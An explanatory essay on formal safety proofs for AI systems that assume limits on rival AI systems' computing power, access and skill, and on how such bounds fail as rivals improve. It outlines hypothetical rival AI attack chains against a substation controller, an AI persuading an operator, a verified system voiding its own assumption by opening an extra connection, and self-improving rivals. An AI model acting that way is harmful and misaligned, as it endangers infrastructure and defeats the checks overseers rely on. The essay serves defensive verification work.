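# Safety guarantees that assume limits on rival AI systems, and what happens as those systems improve

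## What does it mean to bound a rival AI system in a safety proof?

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a mathematical argument that the system will not cause a specified harm, or will cause it with at most a stated probability. Engineers already produce such arguments for aircraft controllers and small, critical pieces of software. Using a method called formal verification, they describe the system and its surroundings in a formal language, then prove that the harm cannot occur in anything that fits the description, usually with a computer checking each step. In recent years, some researchers have proposed extending this method to advanced AI systems.

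AI systems now often operate around other AI systems, which may belong to competitors, criminals or ordinary customers. In a safety proof, a rival system is any AI system outside the one being verified whose actions can affect whether the safety property holds, even if it isn't hostile. To prove much about a system that has rivals, engineers generally have to assume an upper limit on what the rivals can do, called a capability bound. But AI systems improve, and a bound that looked generous at the time of the proof may be false two years later. The proof's logic would still be valid, but it would no longer show that the safety property holds in the real world.

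### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the framework that most of this discussion uses, in which a guarantee has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, used to work out what an action may lead to. The safety specification formally states which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does.

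An appendix defines this formally. A world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. A specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy π (the system's rule for choosing actions) and a world model *m*. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls within a permissible range.

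A safety proof can represent rival AI systems as a set of possible behaviours, so nobody has to guess the unknown odds that an unfamiliar system will try a particular attack. The modellers include every behaviour they cannot rule out, and the verifier must confirm that the specification holds for each one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this treatment for humans, whom no model predicts well, and it suits AI systems for the same reason. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018), a paper on generating an agent's strategy automatically from a stated goal, describes assumptions as selecting the environment strategies that the agent considers possible. A capability bound does the same for rivals by determining which of their behaviours belong in the set.

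One especially demanding criterion for a guaranteed safe system is that the world model should cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that bear on the specification and, where feasible, overestimate them. Overestimating means including more than will really happen. If engineers assume a rival has a thousand times the computing power that anyone owns and the proof still holds, it covers every existing rival. Because the criterion includes future effects, the bound must also hold for rivals that nobody has built yet.

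Dalrymple and colleagues present this approach as an alternative to relying on tests. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They add that when other AI systems are trying to break a safety measure, those systems may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. This is a fair objection to testing, but a proof must also account for how capable those systems are, and someone has to write a limit on their capabilities into the world model.

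### The guarantee as an if-then statement

With the bound written in, the guarantee reads: if every rival stays within the bound, the probability of harm is at most ε. In symbols, let *R* be the set of rivals within the bound. The verifier establishes that, for every *r* in *R*,

Pr(harm | π, *r*) ≤ ε.

Nothing follows about a rival outside *R*. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) shows how much this leaves open in synthesis, the automatic construction of a program from its specification. The usual target is the implication "assumptions → guarantees", which is false only when the environment keeps to the assumptions and the system breaks the guarantee. Once the environment has broken an assumption, any behaviour satisfies the implication. In the paper's example, a flight control system must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If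 100 or more arrive, a program that meets this specification may stop serving planes altogether or continue to serve them all, and the proof gives no reason to expect either.

A second trap in the same paper is that a system can satisfy a guarantee of the form "if the assumption holds, the system is safe" by making the assumption false. Similarly, a coach who promises to win a match provided that none of his players gets injured can keep the promise by injuring one. A controller whose proof assumes a single network connection does this when it opens a second one to fetch updates, even if no rival has acted. A capability bound should therefore restrict only the rivals, and the verified system should have no way to make the bound false itself.

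How much comfort the guarantee gives depends on a number that the proof does not supply. Let δ be the probability that some rival is outside the bound. Harm can happen with the bound intact, which has probability at most ε, or with the bound broken, which has probability at most δ, so that

Pr(harm) ≤ ε + δ.

If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a hundred, the sum is 0.010001. More proof work could reduce ε to one in a billion, but the sum would barely change. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) presents a theorem that keeps these two kinds of number separate. The software it describes records the actions of AI agents and checks them against what the agents had permission to do. The paper lists seven assumptions. Two are cryptographic: nobody can forge a signature, and nobody can find two records with the same digital fingerprint. Two more concern the integrity of the components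 that hold the signing keys. The remaining three are about deployment, including the assumption that every lasting effect gets into the record. Each of these three has its own probability of failure, which longer keys don't reduce, so good operational practice has to keep it small. Rhodes and Kang limit their claims for the theorem to what those practices can support.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar calculation for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most η in each step, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality over *n* steps with probability at least (1 − η)ⁿ. If a step is an hour and η is one in 100,000, a year of operation gives about 92 per cent. But η has to cover the worst of the *n* steps, which is probably the last if rivals are improving.

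### Computing power, access and skill

Capability bounds come in three kinds, all familiar outside computing. One is a bound on computing power, which limits how much work the opponent can do. The owner of a bicycle lock with four dials relies on this kind of limit. The lock has 10,000 settings, so a thief who tries one every two seconds needs more than five hours to try them all, and the owner assumes nobody will stand there that long.

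A burglar alarm with sensors on the doors and windows relies on a bound on access. It protects against people who come in through a door or window, but not against a burglar who gets in by lifting the roof tiles, however slow or clumsy he is.

The child-resistant cap on a medicine bottle relies on a bound on the child's skill. A small child has the bottle and is strong enough to open it, but cannot yet press and turn the cap at the same time.

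Limits on a rival AI system's computing power, skill, and access are not independent, because the system can sometimes use one to make up for a lack of another. A thief who can feel a safe's dials click doesn't need five hours to open it, so skill can replace computing power. An AI system that talks an employee into plugging in a laptop has used skill to gain access. Stating three separate bounds is still useful because different evidence supports each one, but an argument that they all hold together has to account for these substitutions.

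### Why not allow the rival anything?

Few useful properties can be guaranteed without any bound on the environment. Such a guarantee would be better than a bounded one, and Dalrymple and colleagues place specifications that hold in every possible world at the top of their scale of world models. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) describes the problem in hardware specification. In a simplified version of its example, a device receives requests and cancellations and can issue grants. It must eventually grant every request, and it must not issue a grant in the step after a cancellation. Both rules are reasonable, but no device can obey them in an unrestricted environment, because the environment can block every grant by sending a cancellation at every step.

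Some assumption is necessary, but it has to be chosen carefully. Assuming that cancellations never happen makes the specification achievable, but a device built on that assumption could ignore the cancel signal. Chatterjee and colleagues look for an assumption that is as weak as possible but still sufficient, and they show that in some situations there is no single weakest one. Bounding a rival's capability involves a similar tradeoff. A tight bound makes the proof easy but covers few real rivals, and loosening it may make the proof impossible.

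Security analyses have long specified what an attacker can do, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* follows this practice. One of its examples is translating a program from one programming language into another with a guarantee against specified security holes. The world model for that task includes "what the attacker can/cannot do". Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, likewise ask for precise formal models of an adversary's capabilities, alongside models of the hardware and of the outcomes to avoid.

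Tegmark and Omohundro also make a stronger claim, that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. This is right as a statement about theorems, but a theorem about a physical device is a theorem about a model of the device. They concede this when they discuss tampering. They want hardware that is provably safe against specified levels of attack, and they expect that an adversary who uses enough energy can destroy any piece of it. They also note that the abilities of today's AI systems give a lower bound on those of future adversaries. A safety proof needs an upper bound, and although observing today's systems can reveal that a proposed bound is too low, it can't establish that the bound is high enough for their successors.

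### An invented example: the substation controller

In a hypothetical example, a controller in an electricity substation opens and closes the circuit breakers that feed a town. It accepts a switching command only if the command carries a valid digital signature from the control room. The controller also publishes load data over a network, so outside AI systems can reach it. These include a factory's energy-management agent, which needs only the data, and possibly hostile systems. The safety specification requires that no breaker move unless the control room has issued the command. The engineers have verified the code that checks signatures, and their proof depends on three assumptions about rival systems.

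The computing-power assumption, that no rival can forge a signature, cannot be dropped. Anyone with the public key for checking signatures can try candidates until one passes, so a rival with unlimited computing power will always succeed eventually.

Under the access assumption, rivals can reach the controller only through its network port. They cannot touch the wiring, the maintenance socket or the machine in the control room that holds the signing key.

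The engineers need the skill assumption because they verified the signature check but not the rest of the controller's software. A rival might find a fault in the data service behind the port, use it to run its own code, raise that code's privileges, locate the routine that drives the breakers, and so on. Each step depends on the one before, and the engineers assume that no rival completes the whole chain. Suppose the chain has ten steps and a rival has a 50 per cent chance of completing each one, given that it has completed the previous ones. It then completes the chain about once in 1,000 attempts. A rival with a 90 per cent chance at each step completes it 35 per cent of the time. If the weaker rival can make 1,000 independent attempts, it has a 62 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A usable bound on skill therefore has to limit the number of attempts as well as the success rate.

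More verification could remove this assumption. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) verifies a small software framework through which an AI agent acts, treating the AI as a procedure that may return any action of the permitted type. Whatever the AI returns, the framework emits only effects that the policy allows, and a program has checked the proof. The proof holds however capable the AI is, but it assumes that every outside effect passes through the modelled interface, which is a bound on access. The method also can't verify properties such as truthfulness, which depend on the meaning of what the AI writes. The AI in the paper is inside the framework and is not an outside rival, but the same technique would apply to one. The substation's engineers could prove that the controller handles every possible message correctly, whoever composed it. The controller would still obey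 a message with a perfectly forged signature, however, so the assumption about computing power would remain, as would the one about access.

### Never true, no longer true, no longer checked

When people say that an assumption has failed they may mean quite different things, and the remedies differ accordingly.

A bound may have been false from the start. If a contractor fitted a modem to the substation controller years before the proof and forgot about it, the network port was never the only way in, and the guarantee was void from its first day. Copy Fail, a recently disclosed flaw in the Linux kernel cited by Moon and Varshney, is a real case. It let users gain privileges they should not have, and it had existed for nearly a decade. Any proof that relied on the kernel to keep an ordinary user of an affected machine within bounds had a false premise all that time. When a bound was never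 true, the operator has to correct the model and also review everything that happened under the supposed guarantee.

A bound may become false as rivals improve. Rivals that could complete half of the individual steps of an attack when the engineers wrote the proof may later complete nine in ten. The operator needs to know when the guarantee stops being sound. A bound may also become false because behavior changes, even if abilities stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them, in which case a failure rate measured earlier might no longer apply.

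The bound may also still be true when nobody is checking it. Suppose the inspector who opened the controller's cabinet every spring has retired and no one has taken over the job, but no one has connected anything either. The theorem still applies, and the probability of harm is still at most ε. However, the operator no longer has evidence for either claim and should raise δ a little each year. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for world models that people can audit or monitor during operation because the assumptions in them may hold only part of the time. In this case the proof needs no new mathematics, but the operator needs an inspection to know whether someone has put a modem in the cabinet.

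## How is a bound on an opponent written into a formal model?

"No rival can break into the controller" is too vague for a verifier to use. It needs an exact rule for which behaviours belong in the permitted set. Aviation, cryptography, game theory and network security also deal with opponents, so they had to write such rules long before anyone wanted proofs about AI systems. These fields limit different things about an opponent, and what a model limits determines which improvements in a rival can undo the proof.

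### Limits on movement

Reachability analysis works out which states a moving system can get into. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, describe a version that treats safety as a game between two players, for example two aircraft. The state *x* holds their positions, speeds and headings, and it changes according to

ẋ = *f*(*x*, *a*, *b*), with *a* in *A* and *b* in *B*.

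Here *a* is the verified aircraft's control input at each moment, and *b* is the other aircraft's. The sets *A* and *B* contain the inputs each aircraft can apply, such as turns up to some maximum rate, so *B* is the bound on the opponent.

The analyst marks the states that count as harm. For two aircraft en route, these are the states in which they are within five miles of each other horizontally. The computation then works backwards to find every state from which the second player can force harm, whatever the first player does. From any state outside this "backward reachable set", the first player can stay safe, and the computation produces a control rule for doing so. Bansal and colleagues distinguish the states that lead to harm at exactly a given time from those that lead to harm at any time up to then. A safety proof needs the second set, because two aircraft that would be well apart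 in five minutes could still collide in three.

The model sets no limit on the opponent's skill. It even gives the opponent an advantage, because the second player can take the first player's current input into account at every instant. An AI pilot that becomes a better tactician doesn't weaken the guarantee, since the analysis already assumes perfect tactics. The guarantee would fail only if the aircraft could turn or accelerate harder than *B* allows. The analysis can require a lot of computation, because the traditional method stores values on a grid covering all states. With 100 grid points per variable, three variables need a million points and six need a trillion.

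Engineers use a related method for cars, called set-based prediction. As *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) explains, the software computes all the space that other cars could occupy, removes the parts they could reach only by breaking traffic rules, and plans a path that avoids the rest. In the paper's example, a sign forbids overtaking, so the software removes the space that other cars could reach only by overtaking. This leaves more room to drive in, but the bound now depends on traffic rules as well as on the cars' physical limits.

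*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses reachability analysis to check driving decisions made by a large language model. The model ranks possible actions, such as braking while staying in lane. The software translates each action into a logical formula, adds the traffic rules, and checks whether the car can carry it out without entering space that other road users are predicted to occupy. If no action passes, the car follows a fail-safe plan. Lin and colleagues emphasise that the guarantee depends on how accurate those predictions are. They tested the system with the most likely movement of each surrounding car and also with whole sets of possible movements. A check against the most likely movement covers only one behaviour per car, so a driver who does something slightly unusual is outside the bound.

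### Limits on computation

Cryptographers usually assume a limit on how much work an attacker can do. In concrete security, a scheme is (*t*, ε)-secure if no attacker who performs at most *t* operations succeeds with probability greater than ε. Success has an exact definition, which for a signature scheme can be producing a valid signature on a message that the key's owner never signed. The attacker may use any method that fits within *t* operations.

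Suppose an attacker tries to guess a 128-bit secret key. After *t* guesses, the probability of success is *t*/2¹²⁸. With 2⁸⁰ guesses, or about a trillion trillion, that is 2⁻⁴⁸, or one in 280 trillion. Ten times as much computing power makes success ten times as likely. For the widely used elliptic-curve signatures, the success probability of the best known general attack on an ordinary computer grows roughly with the square of *t*, so ten times the computing power makes success about a hundred times as likely. The designer decides what success probability ε is tolerable and works out the *t* at which an attacker would exceed it.

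No one has proved outright that a practical signature scheme meets such a bound. Cryptographers prove that anyone who could forge signatures with *t* operations could also solve a well-studied mathematical problem with not many more operations, and then assume that the problem is hard. The bound therefore depends on an assumption about the rival's skill as well as its computing power, because a rival that discovered a much faster way to solve the problem could forge signatures without more computers.

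### Limits on memory

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a formal language for describing what the players in a game can bring about. In each round, every player chooses an action, and their choices together determine the next state of the game. The formula ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩φ means that the players in group *A* have strategies that make φ true whatever the other players do.

*Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (Vester, 2013) limits how much those players can remember. A *k*-memory strategy is a machine with *k* internal states. In each round, it chooses an action and updates its internal state based on that internal state and the current state of the game. If *k* is 1, the machine remembers nothing and must choose the same action whenever the game is in the same state.

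The memory limit applies to the players inside the brackets. To bound a rival, an engineer therefore puts the rival there and denies the formula:

¬⟨⟨rival⟩⟩ **F** harm,

where **F** means "eventually" and the rival may use only *k*-memory strategies. In words, the rival has no *k*-memory strategy that forces harm. The engineer should also build the verified system's policy into the rules of the game. Otherwise the formula says only that the system could have done something to avoid the harm, and the system might not do it.

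Suppose a door opens when someone presses 4, 7 and 9 in that order, and the keypad gives no sign of progress. A rival with one internal state can only press the same button forever. With two, it can use at most two different buttons, so the door stays shut. With three, it can open the door by cycling through 4, 7 and 9. If a display showed how many correct digits had been entered, one internal state would be enough, because the rival could read its place in the sequence there. Vester cites an earlier result that when players can see the whole state of the game, memory makes no difference to which plain ATL formulas are true.

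In this logic, the guarantee depends on whether the rival has a winning strategy, however hard that strategy would be to find. The three-state machine that presses 4, 7 and 9 counts as a winning strategy even if the rival would need hundreds of tries to discover the code. So *k* measures the size of a plan but is a poor measure of the skill needed to come up with it.

Limiting memory also has a practical benefit. When players see only part of the game and have unlimited memory, no algorithm can decide in every case whether an ATL formula is true. Vester shows that a fixed limit on memory makes the question decidable and puts it in the same complexity class as the question for players with no memory. Modellers may therefore choose a bound because it makes verification feasible, but a *k* that small is unlikely to describe a real AI system, since one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible contents.

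### Lists of permitted interfaces

A bound on access is usually a list of the channels through which an outsider can affect the system and what can pass through each one. The list for the substation controller has one entry, the network port, which accepts any sequence of bytes. Rivals can send these at any time, but they can't cause any other event in the model.

People who analyse network protocols often use the Dolev–Yao model, named after the computer scientists Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao. Its attacker controls the whole network and can read, block, delay, replay or alter any message. The attacker also has a collection of known items, which grows according to fixed rules. An attacker who knows a message and a key can add the encrypted message to the collection. The rules also let the attacker recover the original from an encrypted message, but only with its key.

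An attacker in this model can take only the steps that the model's rules allow. This keeps the analysis simple enough for software to search for attacks. But a real attacker might find a flaw in the cipher, or work out the key by measuring how much power a chip uses, and the model cannot represent either step.

### Checking every permitted behaviour

Leaving a rival's behaviour open within a permitted set is called nondeterminism. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this differs from randomness. If we model a coin as fair, a million heads in a row is so unlikely that a proof can more or less ignore it. If we specify only that each toss gives heads or tails, a million heads is as permissible as any other sequence, and the verifier has to deal with it. The permitted set can also contain random behaviours, such as tossing a coin with any bias.

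Most permitted sets contain too many behaviours to check one by one, but sometimes a mathematician can identify the worst one and check only that. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, does this for a car following another along a single lane. His proof allows any permitted behaviour from the front car, and from the rear car until it starts to brake. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as the model allows and the rear car accelerates as hard as it can throughout its response time. If the cars don't collide in this case, they don't collide in any permitted case.

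When nobody can identify the worst behaviour, software can compute a region that is certain to contain every outcome, and check the whole region. Overestimating where other cars can go is cautious, but overestimating where one's own car can go may count manoeuvres it can't make. The method of Lin and colleagues overestimates the car's own options, so a non-empty result doesn't prove that a safe manoeuvre exists, and the planning software still has to find one.

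### Why a larger set can only weaken the guarantee

Let *p*(*R*) be the worst-case probability of harm, meaning the highest value (strictly, the least upper bound) of Pr(harm | π, *r*) over all rivals *r* in the set *R*. Suppose a second set *R*′ contains everything in *R* and possibly more. Every rival in *R* is also in *R*′, so the worst case in *R*′ is at least as bad:

*p*(*R*) ≤ *p*(*R*′).

A guarantee proved for the larger set therefore also holds for the smaller one, but the reverse isn't always true. Because the inequality holds for every policy π, redesigning the system can't make the best achievable result against *R*′ better than the best achievable result against *R*.

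Suppose that a number *c* measures capability, and let *R*(*c*) be the set of rivals with capability at most *c*. As *c* increases, the set can only gain members, so the worst-case probability of harm never falls. If the guarantee holds at one level and fails at a higher one, it stops holding at some level in between, called the break point, and fails at every level above that. The margin is the break point divided by rivals' current capability.

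A guarantee that holds at every level has no break point, and its owner doesn't need the bound.

### A worked example: the gap between two cars

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, introduced a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One rule says how much room a car must leave behind the car in front. The other car may brake at any moment, at any rate up to an assumed maximum. The minimum safe gap is

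*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)² / 2*b*ᵣ − *v*f² / 2*b*f,

or zero if this is negative. The rear car's speed is *v*ᵣ and the front car's is *v*f. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, may accelerate at up to *a* during that time, and then brakes at *b*ᵣ or harder. The front car brakes at no more than *b*f, which is the capability bound.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². In the worst case, it travels 15.25 metres and reaches 31 metres per second before it starts to brake. It then needs another 120.1 metres to stop, for a total of 135.4 metres. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 56.25 metres, so the initial gap must be at least the difference, 79.1 metres.

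| Assumed maximum braking of the front car | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 60.4 m |
| 8 m/s² | 79.1 m |
| 10 m/s² | 90.4 m |
| 12 m/s² | 97.9 m |
| 20 m/s² | 112.9 m |
| no limit | 135.4 m |

If the rear car always keeps an 80-metre gap at this speed, the break point is about 8.13 m/s², the braking rate at which the formula gives exactly 80 metres. If the hardest-braking cars on the road reach 8 m/s², the margin is only 1.02. Keeping a gap of 90.4 metres would raise the break point to 10 m/s² and the margin to 1.25.

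When the front car brakes harder than the break point, the proof no longer applies, but the cars don't necessarily collide. Suppose the front car brakes at 9 m/s² and the gap is 80 metres. If the rear car accelerates during its half-second response time, as the worst case assumes, it hits the front car. If it holds its speed instead, it stops 2.5 metres behind the front car.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the formula and also covers two cars driving towards each other. However, further verification can't show how hard the car in front can brake.

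### The price of a loose bound

The gap in the last row of the table, 135.4 metres, is safe even if the car in front stops instantly, so it requires no bound on that car's braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this setting because it means treating every car ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. At 30 metres per second, a lane of five-metre cars carries about 1,280 cars an hour with gaps of 79.1 metres, but only about 770 with gaps of 135.4 metres.

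In other situations no gap is large enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car on a multi-lane road, surrounded by other cars. If those cars may swerve into it at any moment, nothing it does on the road can guarantee its safety, and the only way to rule out a collision is to leave it in the car park.

A loose bound stays valid longer as rivals improve, but it may make the system too slow or too restricted to use. The driver of the rear car can't find the right setting by observation, because they can't see what brakes the car in front has. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set a braking limit that all drivers are entitled to assume.

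Leaving out behaviour that a system could not be blamed for makes sense when the question is who should pay for an accident. Hasuo excludes the possibility that a comet hits the front car and stops it dead, because nobody would hold the rear car responsible. He applies the same reasoning to another driver who cuts in recklessly. But this is a poor reason to leave a behaviour out of a proof about rival AI systems. If an attacker breaks into a substation illegally and causes a blackout, the attacker is to blame, but the town still has no electricity. A bound meant to prevent harm has to include everything rivals might do, allowed or not.

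### Can anyone usefully overestimate a complex world?

Braking is simple physics, but sceptics doubt that anyone can do the same for more complex surroundings, where the set must be large enough to include everything that might happen and small enough to prove something useful. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, says he likes formal verification but thinks its supporters claim too much for it. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he argues that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated. He thinks a world model only moves the problem, because engineers then have to show that the model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what might go wrong.

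His main example is Tegmark and Omohundro's suggestion that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that their products are safe. He estimates that biologists can't explain about 40 per cent of the RNA in the human body, so nobody could write the model that such a proof would need. Other sceptics add that even a perfect theory of the body would need measurements of a particular body that no one can make. They also note that self-driving cars, after years of heavy investment, have no proof that they won't crash.

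Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply that a model must be sound but need not be exact. A sound model may overestimate the range of possible behavior, provided it leaves out nothing that can happen. "The car in front brakes at no more than 12 m/s²" is a very poor prediction of what the driver will do, but if it is true, a proof can rely on it. Dalrymple and colleagues also say that a world model's predictions need not be precise, and that one system can combine a rigorous model of its own machinery with a much looser model of the people around it. A DNA synthesis machine could treat every sequence as dangerous unless it was on an approved list. It would refuse many harmless orders, but the proof would need no theory of the human body, although somebody would still have to decide what went on the list.

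This answers the objection about measurement well, since the braking limit holds whatever the driver's mood. But the set of behaviours the model allows may still be too large to be useful, because a model that allows every behaviour is also sound.

Some evidence from driving suggests that a set can be both sound and useful. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) deals with road users that a car's sensors can't see, such as a vehicle behind a parked lorry. The method assumes that something may be there, allows it a range of possible positions and speeds, and computes everywhere it could go. A trial version of the planner had no collisions in three intersection scenarios and moved through traffic fast enough. But a hidden car is an easy opponent to describe, because its possible behaviour can be bounded with a few numbers.

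Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be a serious danger, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is less convincing because it suggests that the dangerous system could have such a model, but the engineers need one earlier, when they write the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues also reply, more convincingly, that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that they will be both true and tight enough to be useful.

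Engineers can sometimes make a loose model useful by changing the system. Nobody knows what a persuasive AI could talk a substation operator into doing, so a sound model can allow her to do anything her account permits. Engineers can prove very little from that model if the account can open every breaker at once. But if they change the hardware so that she can open only one breaker an hour, they can prove that she will cut off at most one street an hour, however persuasive the AI is.

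### Which bounds come with a number?

Braking rates and numbers of operations have natural units. The verifier can compute a minimum stopping distance from a maximum braking rate, and a maximum probability of finding a key from a maximum number of guesses. Memory size is also a number, even if a realistic one is too large for the verifier to handle.

When the bound is a list of interfaces the rival can reach, there is no single number to raise until the proof fails. Access to the maintenance socket and access to the machine holding the signing key can't be compared on a single scale of capability. The engineers can still add one interface at a time and see which additions make the proof fail, which gives them a list of the channels that have to stay closed.

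A limit on skill is harder to formalise. Suppose the substation's engineers assume that no rival scores above 60 per cent on some test of hacking ability. They can define the set of rivals that score 60 or less, and by the enlargement argument, raising the limit can't strengthen the guarantee. But the verifier also needs a description of what those rivals can do to the controller, which the score doesn't provide. A specialised system might do badly on the test and still be able to exploit the one fault in the data service that matters. The engineers have no rule for turning a score into a set of possible attacks, so they can't use it as they would use a braking limit.

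## What makes a true bound become false?

Suppose all three assumptions about the substation controller were true when its engineers finished the proof. No rival could forge a signature, reach anything except the network port, or complete the whole chain of attack. Some later developments would weaken these bounds gradually over years, so an operator who kept measuring could see the failure coming, while others would make a bound false within an afternoon.

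### More computation and better methods

New hardware gradually weakens a bound on computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a rival that can make 2⁸⁰ guesses at a 128-bit key expanded its computing power that fast, it would need between 11 and 12 years before it could make a million times as many guesses, and its chance of finding the key would still be one in 280 million.

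Better algorithms are harder to foresee. In AI, they let developers train stronger models on the same chips, so rivals improve gradually, but in cryptography a new method can break a bound at once. SIKE was an encryption scheme that had reached the fourth round of the US government's contest for new standards. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru found a mathematical shortcut that recovered a SIKE key in about an hour on a single processor core. Tracking growth in computing power would not have predicted the attack.

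A rival can also spend more computation each time it uses a model, or give the model better tools, such as a debugger. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability. It attributes the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate roughly how much extra computing power makes up for having a weaker model. They assume that the useful work of a group of AI researchers is proportional to *KC*^γ, where *K* is the computing power used to run the model and *C* is the exponential of the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Older studies imply that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3, so one extra index point has the same effect as 16 to 35 per cent more computing power. If that relationship held across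 large gaps, a rival 16 points behind could catch up by using 11 to 120 times as much computing power. It may well not hold, because the estimate is out of date, combines two studies of different tasks, and concerns research rather than hacking. Even so, a bound on a rival's skill means little unless it also specifies how much computing power the rival may use.

### Copied skill

A rival that copies a skill doesn't have to pay for the training that produced it. Many rivals could therefore have the strongest skills even if few organisations can afford the largest training runs.

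One way to copy is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025, used about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 to train several smaller models. DeepSeek reported that one of these did better than a model of the same size that it had trained through large-scale trial and error. A copier has to collect the answers and run the training, so distillation takes weeks or months to weaken a skill bound.

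An open release can make a bound false faster. Once a developer publishes the file containing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), anyone with enough hardware to run the model has its capabilities the same day and can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

Someone who steals a model's weights gains as much as someone who downloads released weights, and the substation's engineers probably won't learn of the theft. Their bound could then be false even though they know exactly who has trained which models. But neither release nor theft gives the recipient more chips, so a limit on how many copies they can run may still hold.

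### Many copies at once

The substation's skill bound also limits the number of attempts, but a rival that can rent servers can go from one copy of a model to thousands within a day. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the most-used internal platform at the AI company Anthropic. If each step of the ten-step chain has even odds, at least one of 30,000 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed.

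Copies of a rival system need far fewer tries if they share their results. A rival that has to start again after every failure needs, on average, about 2,000 tries at individual steps to complete the chain. If any copy that gets past a step tells the others how, they need an average of two tries per step, or 20 in all.

Real copies are not independent. They learned the same things, so a step that defeats one may defeat them all. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues more generally that adding agents and computing power brings more loss and repetition. There are therefore fewer separate chances than copies, but the engineers can't tell in advance how many fewer.

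### New ways in

A bound on access usually fails suddenly, and often the defender breaks it. The utility might give an outside company's AI assistant a login to the control room so that it can read fault reports. The proof assumed that outside systems could reach only the controller's network port, but the assistant can now reach the machine that holds the signing key. A capability test would not detect this change, because no rival has become more capable.

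A rival may also find a channel that nobody created on purpose. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit a way modern processors save time. A program may check that a requested position lies inside a list before reading the entry there. The processor predicts the result of the check and starts reading before the check finishes. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards what it read, but the read has already changed the cache, a small, fast memory. By timing later reads, an attacker can work out what the processor fetched and recover secret data from outside the list.

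A proof that the program never returns anything from outside the list remains correct. Spectre affected machines that ran seL4, an operating-system core with a computer-checked proof that it keeps programs from reading each other's data. That proof expressly excluded timing, so it remained correct, but a user who took it to mean that secrets were safe on that hardware was mistaken.

Processors had worked this way for years before anyone published an attack. The channel already existed, but exploiting it took new skill.

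### Rivals that improve themselves

In all of these cases, something outside the rival changes it, such as a purchase, a theft or a discovery by other people. A rival that contributes to its own development is different, because how fast it improves depends on how capable it already is.

Suppose three rivals start at level 100 on some scale and each gain 10 points in the first month. The first keeps gaining 10 points a month. The second keeps gaining 10 per cent a month. The third also starts at 10 per cent, but its growth rate rises in proportion to its level, so it gains 20 per cent a month once it reaches 200.

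| Month | Gains 10 points | Gains 10 per cent | Percentage rises with level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 130 | 133 | 137 |
| 6 | 160 | 177 | 212 |
| 9 | 190 | 236 | 429 |
| 12 | 220 | 314 | 1,966 |

If the guarantee fails when a rival reaches 250, it lasts 15 months against the steady rival, about ten against the one that grows by a constant percentage, and about seven against the third. After three months, the three rivals are still within seven points of each other, a gap that test error could easily hide. A lasting guarantee therefore needs bounds on both a rival's present level and how fast it can improve at each level it might reach.

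People usually call this recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what counts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Two economists from the Cunningham et al. team, writing for the AI-testing nonprofit METR (2026), note that others use it for any feedback at all. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires gains that continue across a sequence of systems, with each system making the next improvement easier or larger. It adds that progress can speed up in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work, if more contributors work in parallel and share results.

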